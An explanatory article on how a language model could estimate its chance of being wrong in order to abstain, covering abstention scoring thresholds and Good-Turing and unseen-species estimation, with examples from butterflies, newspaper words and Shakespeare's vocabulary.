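# Estimating what a language model does not know, to decide when it should abstain

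## What has to be estimated before a model can decide to abstain

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Many people use these models to look up facts. The models answer almost any question, even when they have no relevant information to draw on, and the answer is then often a fabrication, a plausible but false statement that most of the literature calls a "hallucination". A model can avoid fabricating by abstaining, for example by replying "I don't know", but to abstain at the right moments it needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be wrong.

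Ecologists and linguists faced a related problem decades earlier. They learned to use the items that appeared only once or twice in a sample to estimate how much of a population of species or words the sample had missed. Researchers have since tried the same reasoning on language models.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the openly available model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The replies can be recognised as guesses only because they disagree, and a user who asks once doesn't see the disagreement.

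OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that a blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On a test that awards a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, even that guess scores better on average than abstaining. The same page compares two models on SimpleQA, a test made of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

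### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining earns 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L.

This exceeds zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

The threshold t rises with the penalty. The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of p.

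| Penalty L | Threshold t | p = 0.60 | p = 0.80 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth giving when the penalty L for a wrong answer is 1 or 3, but not when it is 9. For the blind birthday guess, abstaining is better if the penalty exceeds 1/364 of a point. Setting L = 1 also reverses the SimpleQA ranking, with gpt-5-thinking-mini averaging −0.04 points a question and o4-mini averaging −0.51. Both would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, but the standard test mentions no penalty and so provides no incentive to abstain.

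The rule is old. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces it to work by Chow in 1970 on when a classifier should reject a case. It also appears on other scales. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, award 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong one; subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives back the penalty version. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses 1 − t, 0 and −t, which makes the expected score for answering simply p − t. The decision is the same on every scale. (In their 2025 paper Kalai and colleagues pair t = 0.75 with a penalty of 2, a slip: the formula gives 3.)

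All of this takes p as given, but a model told the rule may still estimate p poorly. In 2026 Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring in the prompt. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but all four still scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, which means that fewer than 75% and 90%, respectively, of the answers they gave were right. According to Moon, to follow such a rule a model needs to have abstaining available as a reply, have a usable estimate of its probability of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. Statistics can help with the estimate.

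### How a fact comes to be missing

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit it to a very large body of text, the training corpus, by adjusting its parameters (internal numbers) until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next. No labels in the corpus mark statements as true or false. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can learn them from many different examples. A birthday is an arbitrary fact that can't be inferred from other facts, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. In post-training, developers turn the pretrained "base" model into an assistant. They train it on example dialogues and then, commonly, by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's replies and makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. A model can learn to abstain at this stage, but it can also learn to guess. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai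 and colleagues reviewed in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are right. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

A model can therefore get a birthday wrong for several reasons. The training corpus may never have stated the date. The corpus may have stated it, perhaps in one obituary, but training may have left no usable trace of it in the parameters. Or the parameters may hold the date, but the model may fail to produce it in reply to this question.

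In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish storage from recall using only models' behaviour. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each of 13 models the passage leading up to a fact, cut off just before the fact. They counted the fact as stored if the model could complete the passage, or answer a question placed at its end, in more than half of the gradable replies. They then asked about the fact without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played there). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. The two models could not directly recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts, and could not recall 11–12% even when they could reason before answering.

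A model can fail a storage test because the corpus lacked the fact or because the model did not retain it. The test does not distinguish between these causes, and Calderon and colleagues count both as "encoding failures". Their facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in their training data, so missing facts probably caused few of the failures. For the same reason, the high storage rates are weak evidence that a model has stored a date printed in one local newspaper. Within Wikipedia, rarity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited. It could directly recall 63% of the stored facts from the least visited pages and 85% of those from the most visited.

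*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that a model can answer wrongly even when it has stored the fact. The researchers supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. The first token gives away part of the answer, so a correction doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. However, the models could also solve most of the errors that the hint corrected by reasoning without it.

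Whether a model should abstain depends on why it fails to answer correctly. If the training corpus never stated an arbitrary fact, the model cannot work it out by reasoning further, and should abstain or consult a source. If the model failed to recall the fact, a second attempt with some reasoning may find the answer, which the model would miss by abstaining at once. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates could have any of these causes.

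### What a sample says about what it missed

Nobody can list everything a corpus left out, but a sample holds some evidence about its own gaps. For the simplest case, suppose a naturalist nets ten butterflies in a meadow.

| Species | Times caught |
|---|---|
| A | 4 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 2 |
| D | 1 |
| E | 1 |

An item is whatever we are counting. Here each item is a species, but it could also be a word, a fact or a distinct answer. The sample size n is 10. The number of singletons, items seen exactly once, is f1 = 2 (D and E). The number of doubletons, items seen exactly twice, is f2 = 2 (B and C).

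The standard methods assume independent sampling, meaning that every draw comes from the same population with the same probabilities, and no draw changes the chances of the next. A naturalist who catches a cluster of butterflies from one bush breaks this assumption, because after the first catch the next is more likely to be the same species.

The missing mass is the probability that the next butterfly belongs to a species absent from the table. The sample coverage is one minus the missing mass. The missing mass is usually estimated with the Good-Turing estimate, f1/n, which is 0.2 here.

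The number unseen is how many species are missing from the table, counting either all that exist or only those that would appear with more netting. It can differ widely between meadows with the same missing mass. One meadow might have a single unseen species that makes up 20% of its butterflies, while another has 200 unseen species that make up 0.1% each. The missing mass is 0.2 in both. The difference in number unseen matters to someone compiling a species list, but not to someone betting on whether the next butterfly caught will be a new species.

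The two quantities are easy to confuse. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) define coverage as the fraction of all categories that a sample contains, but their formula, 1 − f1/n, estimates a share of probability. The naturalist's five species are 83% of the species in the first meadow and 2% of those in the second, yet the formula gives 80% for both. The two are equal only if the unseen categories are, on average, as common as the seen ones. Papers on abstention, such as Moon's, also use "coverage" for the share of questions a model answers, for which "answer rate" is a safer name.

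The abstention rule requires the probability that a given answer is wrong, 1 − p, rather than either of these quantities, and counts of items do not give that probability without further assumptions. Suppose a model gives the same wrong birthday ten times out of ten. The estimated missing mass is zero because there are no singletons, yet the answer is wrong. If the model is instead asked ten times to name a theorem and gives ten different real ones, every item is a singleton and the estimated missing mass is 1, although all the answers are correct. Repetition is a sign of correctness only when a question has few right answers and the model's errors tend to differ from one another.

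### Which population the sample comes from

For a language model there are at least three populations that somebody could sample, and "unseen" means something different in each.

One population consists of facts in the world, with the training corpus as the sample. An unseen fact is one that the corpus never states. The developer can count the facts in the corpus, and so can outsiders if the developer publishes it, provided they can recognise two differently worded sentences as the same fact. In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that fabrication rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in training. Independence is doubtful for real corpora because websites copy one another. A birthday that ten sites copied from one obituary looks well attested, though only one source recorded it. Kalai and colleagues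 also concede that their analysis unrealistically assumes that the training data contain dialogues whose prompts follow the same distribution as the questions the model will later face. Even a perfect estimate of the missing mass would be an average over a class of facts, such as birthdays, and could not be used to tell whether the corpus contains a particular person's birthday. Nor can counts be used to tell whether the model retained a fact in the corpus or can recall it.

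A second population is everything a model can say about a domain, sampled by prompting it repeatedly. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, prompted models 30,000 times, asking for 20 mathematical theorems each time. ChatGPT-4o produced 702 distinct theorems that passed their checks, and they estimated that a hundred times as much prompting would bring the total to 1,189. An unseen theorem here is one the model would eventually name. Theorems it could never name are outside the population, so a large unseen number indicates knowledge the model has yet to show, which is nearly the opposite of ignorance. Anyone with access to the model and a reference work to check against can do the counting. Li and colleagues matched names to Wikipedia, MathSciNet and ProofWiki and discarded the rest, which removes fabrications from the count. Their draws are not fully independent,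 because a model is unlikely to list the same theorem twice in one reply.

The remaining population is the set of answers a model might give to one question. McCabe and colleagues drew ten replies to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "15 June" and "June 15th" would count as one item. An unseen answer is one the model would sometimes give but did not give in those ten replies. Anyone who can repeat a question can count the answers that appear, without access to the corpus or the model's parameters. Separate replies to the same prompt are independent draws as long as the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. If it is set to always pick the most probable token, all ten replies will be the same.

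This sample bears on the specific question, as the abstention rule requires, but it describes the model's answers and doesn't directly measure anything about the world. It is also very small. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, so n = 3 and f1 = 3, and f1/n estimates a 100% chance of a new date on the fourth try. That cannot be quite right, because the model could repeat one of the three dates.

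## Estimating the chance that the next item is new

Three replies are too few for f1/n to be of much use. In a sample of many thousands, it is usually close to the true chance that the next item is new, and we can compute it without knowing how many items exist or how common they are.

Alan Turing arrived at the estimate during the Second World War, while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park. I. J. Good, his main statistical assistant in 1941, dates Turing's wartime statistics to 1940 or 1941 in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979). Secrecy kept the codebreaking out of print until the 1970s, but Good published the method with proofs in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) and credited Turing with its central formula. Good wrote about animals and species to be concrete, and mentioned literary vocabulary,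 accident proneness and chess openings as other uses.

### Leaving one draw out

The expected missing mass after n draws is the probability that draw n + 1 is an item not among the first n. We don't have draw n + 1, so Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, derives an estimate by using the existing draws in its place. We set aside each draw in turn, treat it as the next one, and check whether its item appears among the other n − 1. The estimate is the fraction of draws whose item does not.

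In the naturalist's sample of ten butterflies, one of the four from species A is not new when set aside, because three others of its species remain, but the only D is new because none remain. A draw is new exactly when its item is a singleton. D and E are singletons, so two of the ten draws are new. In general, f1 of n draws are new.

Each check compares one draw with the other n − 1, so f1/n is an unbiased estimate (right on average over many samples) of the missing mass after n − 1 draws. It is slightly too high on average for the missing mass after n draws, because the last draw may have produced a new item and so reduced the missing mass.

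The size of the bias follows from a short calculation. Let p now stand for the probability of drawing a particular item (and not, as before, for the chance that an answer is right). The item escapes n independent draws with probability (1 − p)^n, and when it does, it adds p to the missing mass. Summing over all items in the population gives

expected missing mass = Σ p(1 − p)^n.

The item is a singleton if it turns up in one of the n draws and escapes the other n − 1, which has probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Summing over items and dividing by n gives

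expected value of f1/n = Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1).

The second sum minus the first is the bias:

bias = Σ p²(1 − p)^(n−1).

None of these terms is negative, so the estimate is never too low on average. Since np(1 − p)^(n−1) is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so p(1 − p)^(n−1) can't exceed 1/n. Each term of the bias is p times that quantity, and the values of p add up to 1, so the bias lies between 0 and 1/n.

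For a meadow with 100 equally common species and a sample of 100 butterflies, the expected missing mass is 0.99^100, or 0.366, and the expected estimate is 0.99^99, or 0.370. The bias is 0.004, less than half the limit of 0.01. The argument assumes only that the draws are independent, so it holds for any number of species, whether or not they are equally common.

### How far one estimate can be off

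An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a particular sample. Both f1/n and the missing mass vary from sample to sample, so an error bound has to account for both.

Limiting how far f1/n can stray from its expected value is fairly easy, because swapping one draw for another changes the number of singletons by at most 2, so a standard inequality applies. The missing mass is harder because it is a sum over items whose probabilities may differ by many orders of magnitude, and the standard inequalities don't help there. McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, solved this problem by using the fact that the items share the same n draws. If one item is absent, the others are a little more likely to be present, so the total varies less than it otherwise might.

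Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, combined these results with the limit on the bias. For any population, with probability at least 1 − g, the estimate differs from the missing mass by no more than

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/g)/n).

Suppose f1/n is 0.20 and we accept a 5% risk of being wrong, so g = 0.05. With 1,000 draws the margin is about 0.16, so the missing mass could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.36. With 1,000,000 draws the margin is about 0.005, and the range narrows to 0.195 to 0.205. Halving the margin takes about four times as many draws. With only 10 draws the margin is greater than 1, so the missing mass could be anything from 0 to 1.

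The margin is wide because it has to hold for every possible population. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, instead studied the average squared error of f1/n and showed that, for large n, it is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n for the worst population. A population with about 1.17 equally common items for every draw in the sample is close to the worst.

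They also asked how much better a different method could do, and placed the minimax risk between 0.25/n and 0.618/n. The minimax risk is the smallest average squared error that any method can guarantee whatever the population. The lower figure comes from considering a population in which one item accounts for at least half the probability and a huge number of equally rare items share the rest. A sample almost certainly includes the common item but only a tiny fraction of the rare ones, so the missing mass is almost exactly one minus the common item's probability. Estimating that is like estimating how often a biased coin lands heads, and no method can guarantee an average squared error below about 0.25/n from n tosses.

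The table compares the three figures. The last two columns are square roots of average squared errors, so they are on the same scale as the estimate.

| Draws n | 95% margin for any population | Typical error of f1/n, worst population | Lowest such error any method could guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.161 | 0.025 | at least 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.051 | 0.008 | at least 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.0008 | at least 0.0005 |

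A cleverer method could therefore reduce the worst-case typical error by a little over a third at most. More data is the main remedy.

When the missing mass is small, the margin that holds for any population is of little use. Good analysed 15,609 moths of 240 species from a light trap at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. Thirty-five species turned up once, so the estimated missing mass was 35/15,609, or 0.0022. The 95% margin is 0.041, some 18 times the estimate. Good put the standard error at 5/15,609 and thought that 8/15,609 might be safer. Rajaraman and colleagues give a formula that uses the sample itself: for large n, the average squared error is about

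(1/n) × [2f2/n + (f1/n)(1 − f1/n)],

with the expected counts standing in for f1 and f2. With Good's observed counts, 35 singletons and 11 doubletons, the typical error comes to 7.5/15,609, inside the range Good had suggested. For samples of this size a calculation of this kind is a better guide than the universal margin, though it is an approximation and not a guarantee.

### Items seen more than once

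The same argument gives estimates for items already in the sample. Write f_r for the number of items seen exactly r times. Set a draw aside as before, but now count how many times its item appears among the remaining draws. The answer is r exactly when the full sample contains the item r + 1 times, and (r + 1) f_(r+1) of the draws are of that sort. The estimated probability that the next draw is some item seen r times so far is therefore (r + 1) f_(r+1)/n. With r = 0 this is f1/n again. Sharing the probability equally among the f_r items gives each of them r*/n, where

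r* = (r + 1) f_(r+1) / f_r.

This is the full Good-Turing formula, where r* is an adjusted count. Using r/n as the probability of an item seen r times would leave no probability for unseen items, because those estimates already add up to 1 over the items in the sample. The adjusted counts are usually a little lower than the real ones, which leaves room for the missing mass.

Good applied this to a sample of 43,989 words of American newspaper English, which contained 6,001 distinct words. A learner who knew only those 6,001 words would still find about 6.7% of the words in further newspapers new. Without the 2,976 singletons, the words that appeared only once in the sample, the learner would find 11.6% new. The difference puts the singletons' share of newspaper English at 4.9%, compared with 6.8% of the sample, so each should count as roughly 0.7 of an appearance when estimating its frequency.

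Raw counts often give absurd results in this formula. In the butterfly sample f1 = 2, f2 = 2, f3 = 0 and f4 = 1. A species caught once gets an adjusted count of 2 × 2/2 = 2, and a species caught twice gets 3 × 0/2 = 0. Species D, caught once, would make up 20% of the meadow's butterflies, while species B, caught twice, would make up none. The formula also assigns 40% to species caught exactly three times, even though the sample has no such species.

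The moths have the same problem as the ten butterflies, despite the larger sample. Eleven species were caught twice, 15 three times and 14 four times, so the raw formula gives an adjusted count of 4.1 for a species caught twice but 3.7 for one caught three times. Good therefore smoothed the sequence f1, f2, f3 and so on before applying the formula. He tried four methods, including curves drawn by eye and a formula due to the statistician Ronald Fisher. The adjusted count for a species caught once ranged from 1.0 to 1.4 depending on the method. The missing mass varied much less, because three of the methods left f1 at 35 and Fisher's raised it to 40, which is within the standard error. Smoothing is usually unnecessary when only the missing mass is needed.

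The rest of the formula was hard to use because it needs smoothing. Gale, in *Good-Turing Smoothing Without Tears*, suggests that this difficulty may have held back the method in computational linguistics. Gale and Sampson (1995), in *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, offered a simpler smoothing procedure and tried it on patterns of consonants and weak vowels in recorded English speech. Their sample had 30,902 strings, 120 of which occurred only once, so the estimated missing mass was 0.0039. No string occurred 11 times, so the raw formula gives every string that occurred 10 times a probability of zero.

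Their procedure first spreads the number of strings at each frequency r over the gaps around it. If one string occurred 110 times, and the nearest frequencies with any strings are 100 and 120, the number at 110 changes from 1 to 2 × 1/(120 − 100) = 0.1. The procedure then plots the logarithm of these averaged numbers against the logarithm of r and fits a straight line, because language data usually fall close to one. Starting from r = 1, it uses the raw numbers while they give an r* significantly different from the line's, and uses the line from then on. Finally, it rescales the probabilities of the seen items to add up to 1 − f1/n. In the speech data, this reduced a count of 1 to 0.76 and a count of 2 to 1.71, while the count of the most common string fell only from 7,846 to 7,839.

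Gale and Sampson tested the procedure on 20 artificial texts of 100,000 words each, in which they had set the true probability of every word. For words seen between 0 and 10 times, the estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.15. Splitting the text in half and using each half to correct the other gave estimates off by a factor of about 1.5. Adding a half to every count, an older method, gave estimates off by a factor of about 3, even though the researchers had supplied the number of unseen words. They expected larger errors on real text, where the draws are not independent because one use of a word makes another more likely.

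### What linguists did with the ratio

Before neural networks became standard, a typical language model predicted the next word from how often each candidate had followed the previous two words in its corpus. Even a very large corpus lacks most of the three-word sequences that people might use. The plain estimate r/n gives each missing sequence a probability of zero. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a single missing sequence gives the whole sentence a probability of zero.

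Good-Turing estimation handles this by setting aside f1/n for unseen sequences and reducing the counts of the others to match. It does not specify how to divide the reserved probability among the unseen sequences, and it does not distinguish ordinary phrases that happened not to come up from strings that no speaker would produce. Gale and Sampson advise using whatever else one knows about the sequences to divide it. For example, a developer might give more to a sequence whose separate words are common.

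The linguist Harald Baayen used the same ratio to measure the productivity of a word-forming pattern, or how readily speakers make new words with it. For the English ending *-ness*, the ratio is the number of *-ness* words that occur exactly once in a corpus, divided by the total number of occurrences of *-ness* words. This is f1/n with the sample limited to one pattern, so it estimates the chance that the next *-ness* word will be new to the corpus. Speakers still coin words in *-ness*, and many of these occur only once. Hardly anyone coins words with the *-th* of "warmth", so its few words recur and the ratio is close to zero.

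Gale and Sampson wanted to know whether the Chinese nouns that take the plural ending *men* form a closed list. If they did, software that divides Chinese text into words could store them all. A corpus contained 6,551 occurrences of 683 different nouns with the ending. The word for "people" accounted for 1,918 of these occurrences, and 268 nouns occurred only once. Baayen's measure is therefore 268/6,551, or 0.041, so about one in 24 further occurrences would be of a noun not in the corpus.

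Gale and Sampson used the adjusted count for singletons, 2f2/f1, to decide whether the class was open. A large sample from a closed class includes most items several times, so singletons become scarce and the adjusted count rises above 1. Here, with 112 doubletons, it was 0.84, so they concluded that the class was open, or at least much larger than 683.

In all these uses, the number of singletons is divided by the number of draws, not the number of distinct items. Singletons were 39% of the distinct Chinese nouns and 50% of the distinct newspaper words, but the estimated missing mass was 4% for the nouns and 7% for the newspaper words.

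### Why the estimate suits word frequencies

Whether f1/n is worth computing depends on how much of the population's probability belongs to rare items. Ohannessian and Dahleh's *Distribution-Dependent Performance of the Good-Turing Estimator for the Missing Mass* compares f1/n with "trivial" estimators, which use the sample size n but ignore what the sample contains. If a trivial estimator is as accurate, there is no point in counting singletons.

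They define an accrual function F(x), the total probability of all items whose individual probability is x or less. The accrual rate measures how fast F(x) shrinks as x approaches zero. If F(x) behaves like x^ρ for small x, the rate is ρ. A low rate means a heavy tail, in which very rare items together make up a sizeable share of the population. (Two sentences in the paper state this backwards, but the theorems are clear.) The main result is that for large n the expected missing mass falls roughly as 1/n^ρ.

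The table works this out for three populations.

| Population | Accrual rate | Expected singletons, n = 10,000 | Expected singletons, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six equally likely items | infinite | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Each item half as likely as the one before | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Probability proportional to 1/rank² | 1/2 | 69 | 691 |

In the first population, a large sample misses nothing, so 0 would be a good enough estimate. In the second, the sample contains one or two singletons on average, however large it grows. One could have chosen 1.4/n as the estimate before sampling, and the observed number of singletons adds little except noise. In the third, the number of singletons keeps growing, and the missing mass is still 0.0007 after a million draws.

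Ohannessian and Dahleh prove that whenever the rate is above 1, the formula 1/n eventually matches the performance guarantees of the Good-Turing estimate. Below 1, no single formula works for every population. At a million draws, the missing mass is on the order of 0.001 if the rate is 1/2 and 0.03 if the rate is 1/4, so a formula suited to one is badly wrong for the other. We would need to know the rate beforehand to choose between formulas, but we can estimate the missing mass in both cases without it by counting singletons.

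These results describe the limit as n grows, and a real sample may be far from it. A meadow with 10,000 equally common species has an infinite accrual rate, because no species is rarer than 1 in 10,000, but after 5,000 catches about 61% of the probability is still unseen. The Good-Turing estimate would come close to that figure, whereas 1/n would give 0.02%. The relevant quantity for a given sample is the total probability of items expected at most once in n draws, those with p of about 1/n or less. The accrual function at 1/n gives this total. Ohannessian and Dahleh point out that if we replace the true probabilities in that function with the observed frequencies, the items at or below 1/n are the singletons and the result is f1/n.

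Word frequencies have a very heavy tail. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank in the frequency list, so the hundredth most common word is about a tenth as frequent as the tenth. More generally, frequency falls as 1/rank^a, with a somewhat above 1, and the accrual rate is 1 − 1/a if the vocabulary is unlimited. Gale and Sampson gave their artificial texts values of a from 1.1 to 1.4, which they considered typical of real language. These values give accrual rates between 0.09 and 0.29. At such rates, making a corpus a thousand times larger divides the missing mass by only about 2 to 7, so even an enormous corpus leaves enough missing mass to be worth estimating.

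## Estimating how many items remain unseen

Someone planning a longer search usually wants to know how many new items they will find, and the missing mass is of little help with this.

In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, the British naturalist Alexander Corbet asked Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would add. Corbet had a table of how many species he had caught once, twice and so on. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) reproduces the table up to 15 catches.

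| Times caught | Species | Times caught | Species | Times caught | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 6 | 22 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 74 | 7 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 44 | 8 | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| 5 | 29 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 6 |

Fisher published a model in 1943 with Corbet and C. B. Williams. Efron and Thisted (1976), in an earlier *Estimating the number of unseen species*, explain how it works. Species differ in how often they enter a trap, and Fisher assumed that these rates follow a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters. In the version he liked best, the expected number of species caught r times is

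f_r = f1 c^(r−1)/r,

where c is a constant, usually just below 1. With 118 singletons this gives about 59 species caught twice and 39 caught three times, against Corbet's 74 and 44. A new trip k times as long as the first should then find (f1/c) ln(1 + ck) new species, or about 82 when k = 1.

### An estimate without Fisher's curve

In 1956 Good and G. H. Toulmin found a formula that needs no assumption about how common the species are. Suppose a species turns up λ times on average in a trip of the original length. If catches are independent, the first trip misses the species with probability e^(−λ), and a second trip k times as long catches it at least once with probability 1 − e^(−kλ). Summing over all species gives

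expected new species = Σ e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−kλ)).

Nobody knows the values of λ, but we can expand the bracket as a series:

1 − e^(−kλ) = kλ − (kλ)²/2! + (kλ)³/3! − …

The expected number of species caught exactly r times on the first trip is Σ e^(−λ)λ^r/r!. Each term of the series therefore corresponds to one entry in Corbet's table, and using the observed counts in place of the expected ones gives

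estimated new species = k f1 − k² f2 + k³ f3 − …

The signs alternate to correct for counting a species more than once. The first term estimates how many butterflies on the second trip will belong to species that the first trip missed. Some of those butterflies will share a species, so the first term overcounts the new species. The second term subtracts the expected number of same-species pairs among them, the third adds back the triples, and so on. A new species caught three times contributes three butterflies, three pairs and one triple, so it adds 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 to the total.

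For another two years in Malaya, k = 1 and the sum is

118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75.

If a trip catches a single butterfly, k = 1/n, so the first term is f1/n, which is the Good-Turing estimate, and the later terms are negligible.

The sum is reliable up to a doubling of the sample. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, proves that for k up to 1 its average squared error never exceeds k(k + 1)n, and that no method can guarantee less than kn. At k = 1, a better method could therefore reduce the worst-case squared error by at most half. Eriksson also provides the first theoretically justified prediction intervals for the sum. At k = 1, the estimated variance is the number of species seen plus the number predicted. The table has 435 species, so the variance is about 435 + 75 = 510 and the 95% interval is 31 to 119 new species. Including Corbet's more common species,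 which the table omits, would widen the interval.

### Extrapolating beyond a doubling

If Corbet had planned four more years instead of two, k would be 2, and the sum would begin 236 − 296 + 352 − 384. The full sum is 8,388 new species, and without its last term it would be −188,220. Both figures are absurd, because the number of new species can't be negative or exceed the number of butterflies caught from unseen species. The expected number of those butterflies on the whole trip is only 236, the first term of the sum.

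The formula is still right on average, but each species caught r times now counts 2^r times. A single species caught 15 times adds 32,768 to the estimate, and one caught 14 times subtracts 16,384, so the result depends almost entirely on chance differences among fairly common species.

Stopping the sum early does not solve the problem, because the running totals swing more widely with each added term (236, −60, 292, −92, 836). Orlitsky and colleagues prove that for every fixed stopping point there is a population on which the error stays large no matter how big the sample is. In their example, all species are equally common and each appears k + 1 times on average, where k is the number of terms kept.

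Good and Toulmin had suggested a standard method for stabilizing such series, and Efron and Thisted showed that it is equivalent to taking a weighted average of the running totals. Successive totals tend to err in opposite directions, so their errors largely cancel. The weight on the total after j terms is the chance of getting j heads in a fixed number of tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(1 + k). In practice, we multiply term r of the original sum by the chance of at least r heads. The table shows the effect for k = 2 and nine tosses.

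| Times caught | Species | Multiplier in the plain sum | Multiplier after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 2 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 74 | −4 | −3.43 |
| 3 | 44 | 8 | 4.98 |
| 5 | 29 | 32 | 4.64 |
| 9 | 20 | 512 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 6 | 32,768 | 0 |

With these weights, Corbet's counts give an estimate of 153 new species in four more years, with a standard error of 63. Fisher's formula gives 130. The averaging makes the random error much smaller but introduces some bias, which grows with k.

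### How many words Shakespeare knew

Efron and Thisted applied the method to Shakespeare, treating each distinct word as a species. His known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are distinct, counting "girl" and "girls" separately. He used 14,376 of them once and 4,343 twice.

For a newly discovered body of Shakespeare's writing as long as his known works, the plain sum gives an estimate of 11,430 distinct words that don't appear in the known works, with a standard error of 178. Averaging over nine terms gives 11,441, and the general form of Fisher's model gives 11,483.

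For ten times as much new text, Fisher's model gives 57,704 new words and the nine-term average gives 45,188 with a standard error of about 4,000. Averaging over 19 terms gives 53,867, but with a standard error of about 700,000.

Efron and Thisted estimated a range for the number of new words without assuming Fisher's curve. They considered every population of words whose expected counts were within about one standard error of the observed counts. They then used linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity under constraints, to find the populations with the fewest and the most new words.

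| New text, as a multiple of the known works | Fewest new words | Most new words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,205 | 11,732 |
| 3 | 23,828 | 29,411 |
| 5 | 29,898 | 45,865 |
| 10 | 34,640 | 86,600 |
| 20 | 35,530 | 167,454 |
| Unlimited | 35,554 | No limit |

From the last row, they conclude that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words he never used. "Knew" here means that he would eventually have used them if he had gone on writing the same sort of work forever. The estimate has no upper limit because the counts can't exclude a huge number of extremely rare words. A million further words, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing anywhere in the works, would have added about one word to the concordance. *Words words words*, published in Significance, instead used capture-recapture, which infers a total from the overlap between several lists. Its estimates were no more precise, with very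 rough bounds of 25,000 and 79,000 words for the whole vocabulary.

The missing mass for the same text is 14,376/884,647, or 1.6%. A reader who had learned all 31,534 words would therefore recognise about 98.4% of the words in a newly found play, yet would know less than half of Shakespeare's vocabulary. This is possible because the unused words are so rare. If there are 35,000 of them, each would appear on average about once in 2 million words, more than twice the length of everything he wrote. If there are a million, the missing mass is still 1.6%, but each word is even rarer. As with the two meadows, we can't work out the number of unseen words from the missing mass alone.

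### Testing a newly found poem

In 1985 the scholar Gary Taylor announced that he had found an unknown poem by Shakespeare, "Shall I Die?", in a manuscript volume. Thisted and Efron tested the claim by predicting how many rare words a poem of that length should contain. *Statistics [02]: Shakespear’s New Poem* (2021) reproduces their figures.

The poem has 429 words, so the expected number that Shakespeare had used exactly r times elsewhere is 429 times the Good-Turing probability (r + 1) f_(r+1)/n. This gives 6.97 new words, 4.21 words he had used once and 3.33 he had used twice. The actual counts are 9, 7 and 5. The poem has 118 distinct words that he had used fewer than 100 times, against an expected 95. Such a high total is unusual, but two of four undisputed Shakespeare poems exceeded their expected totals by more.

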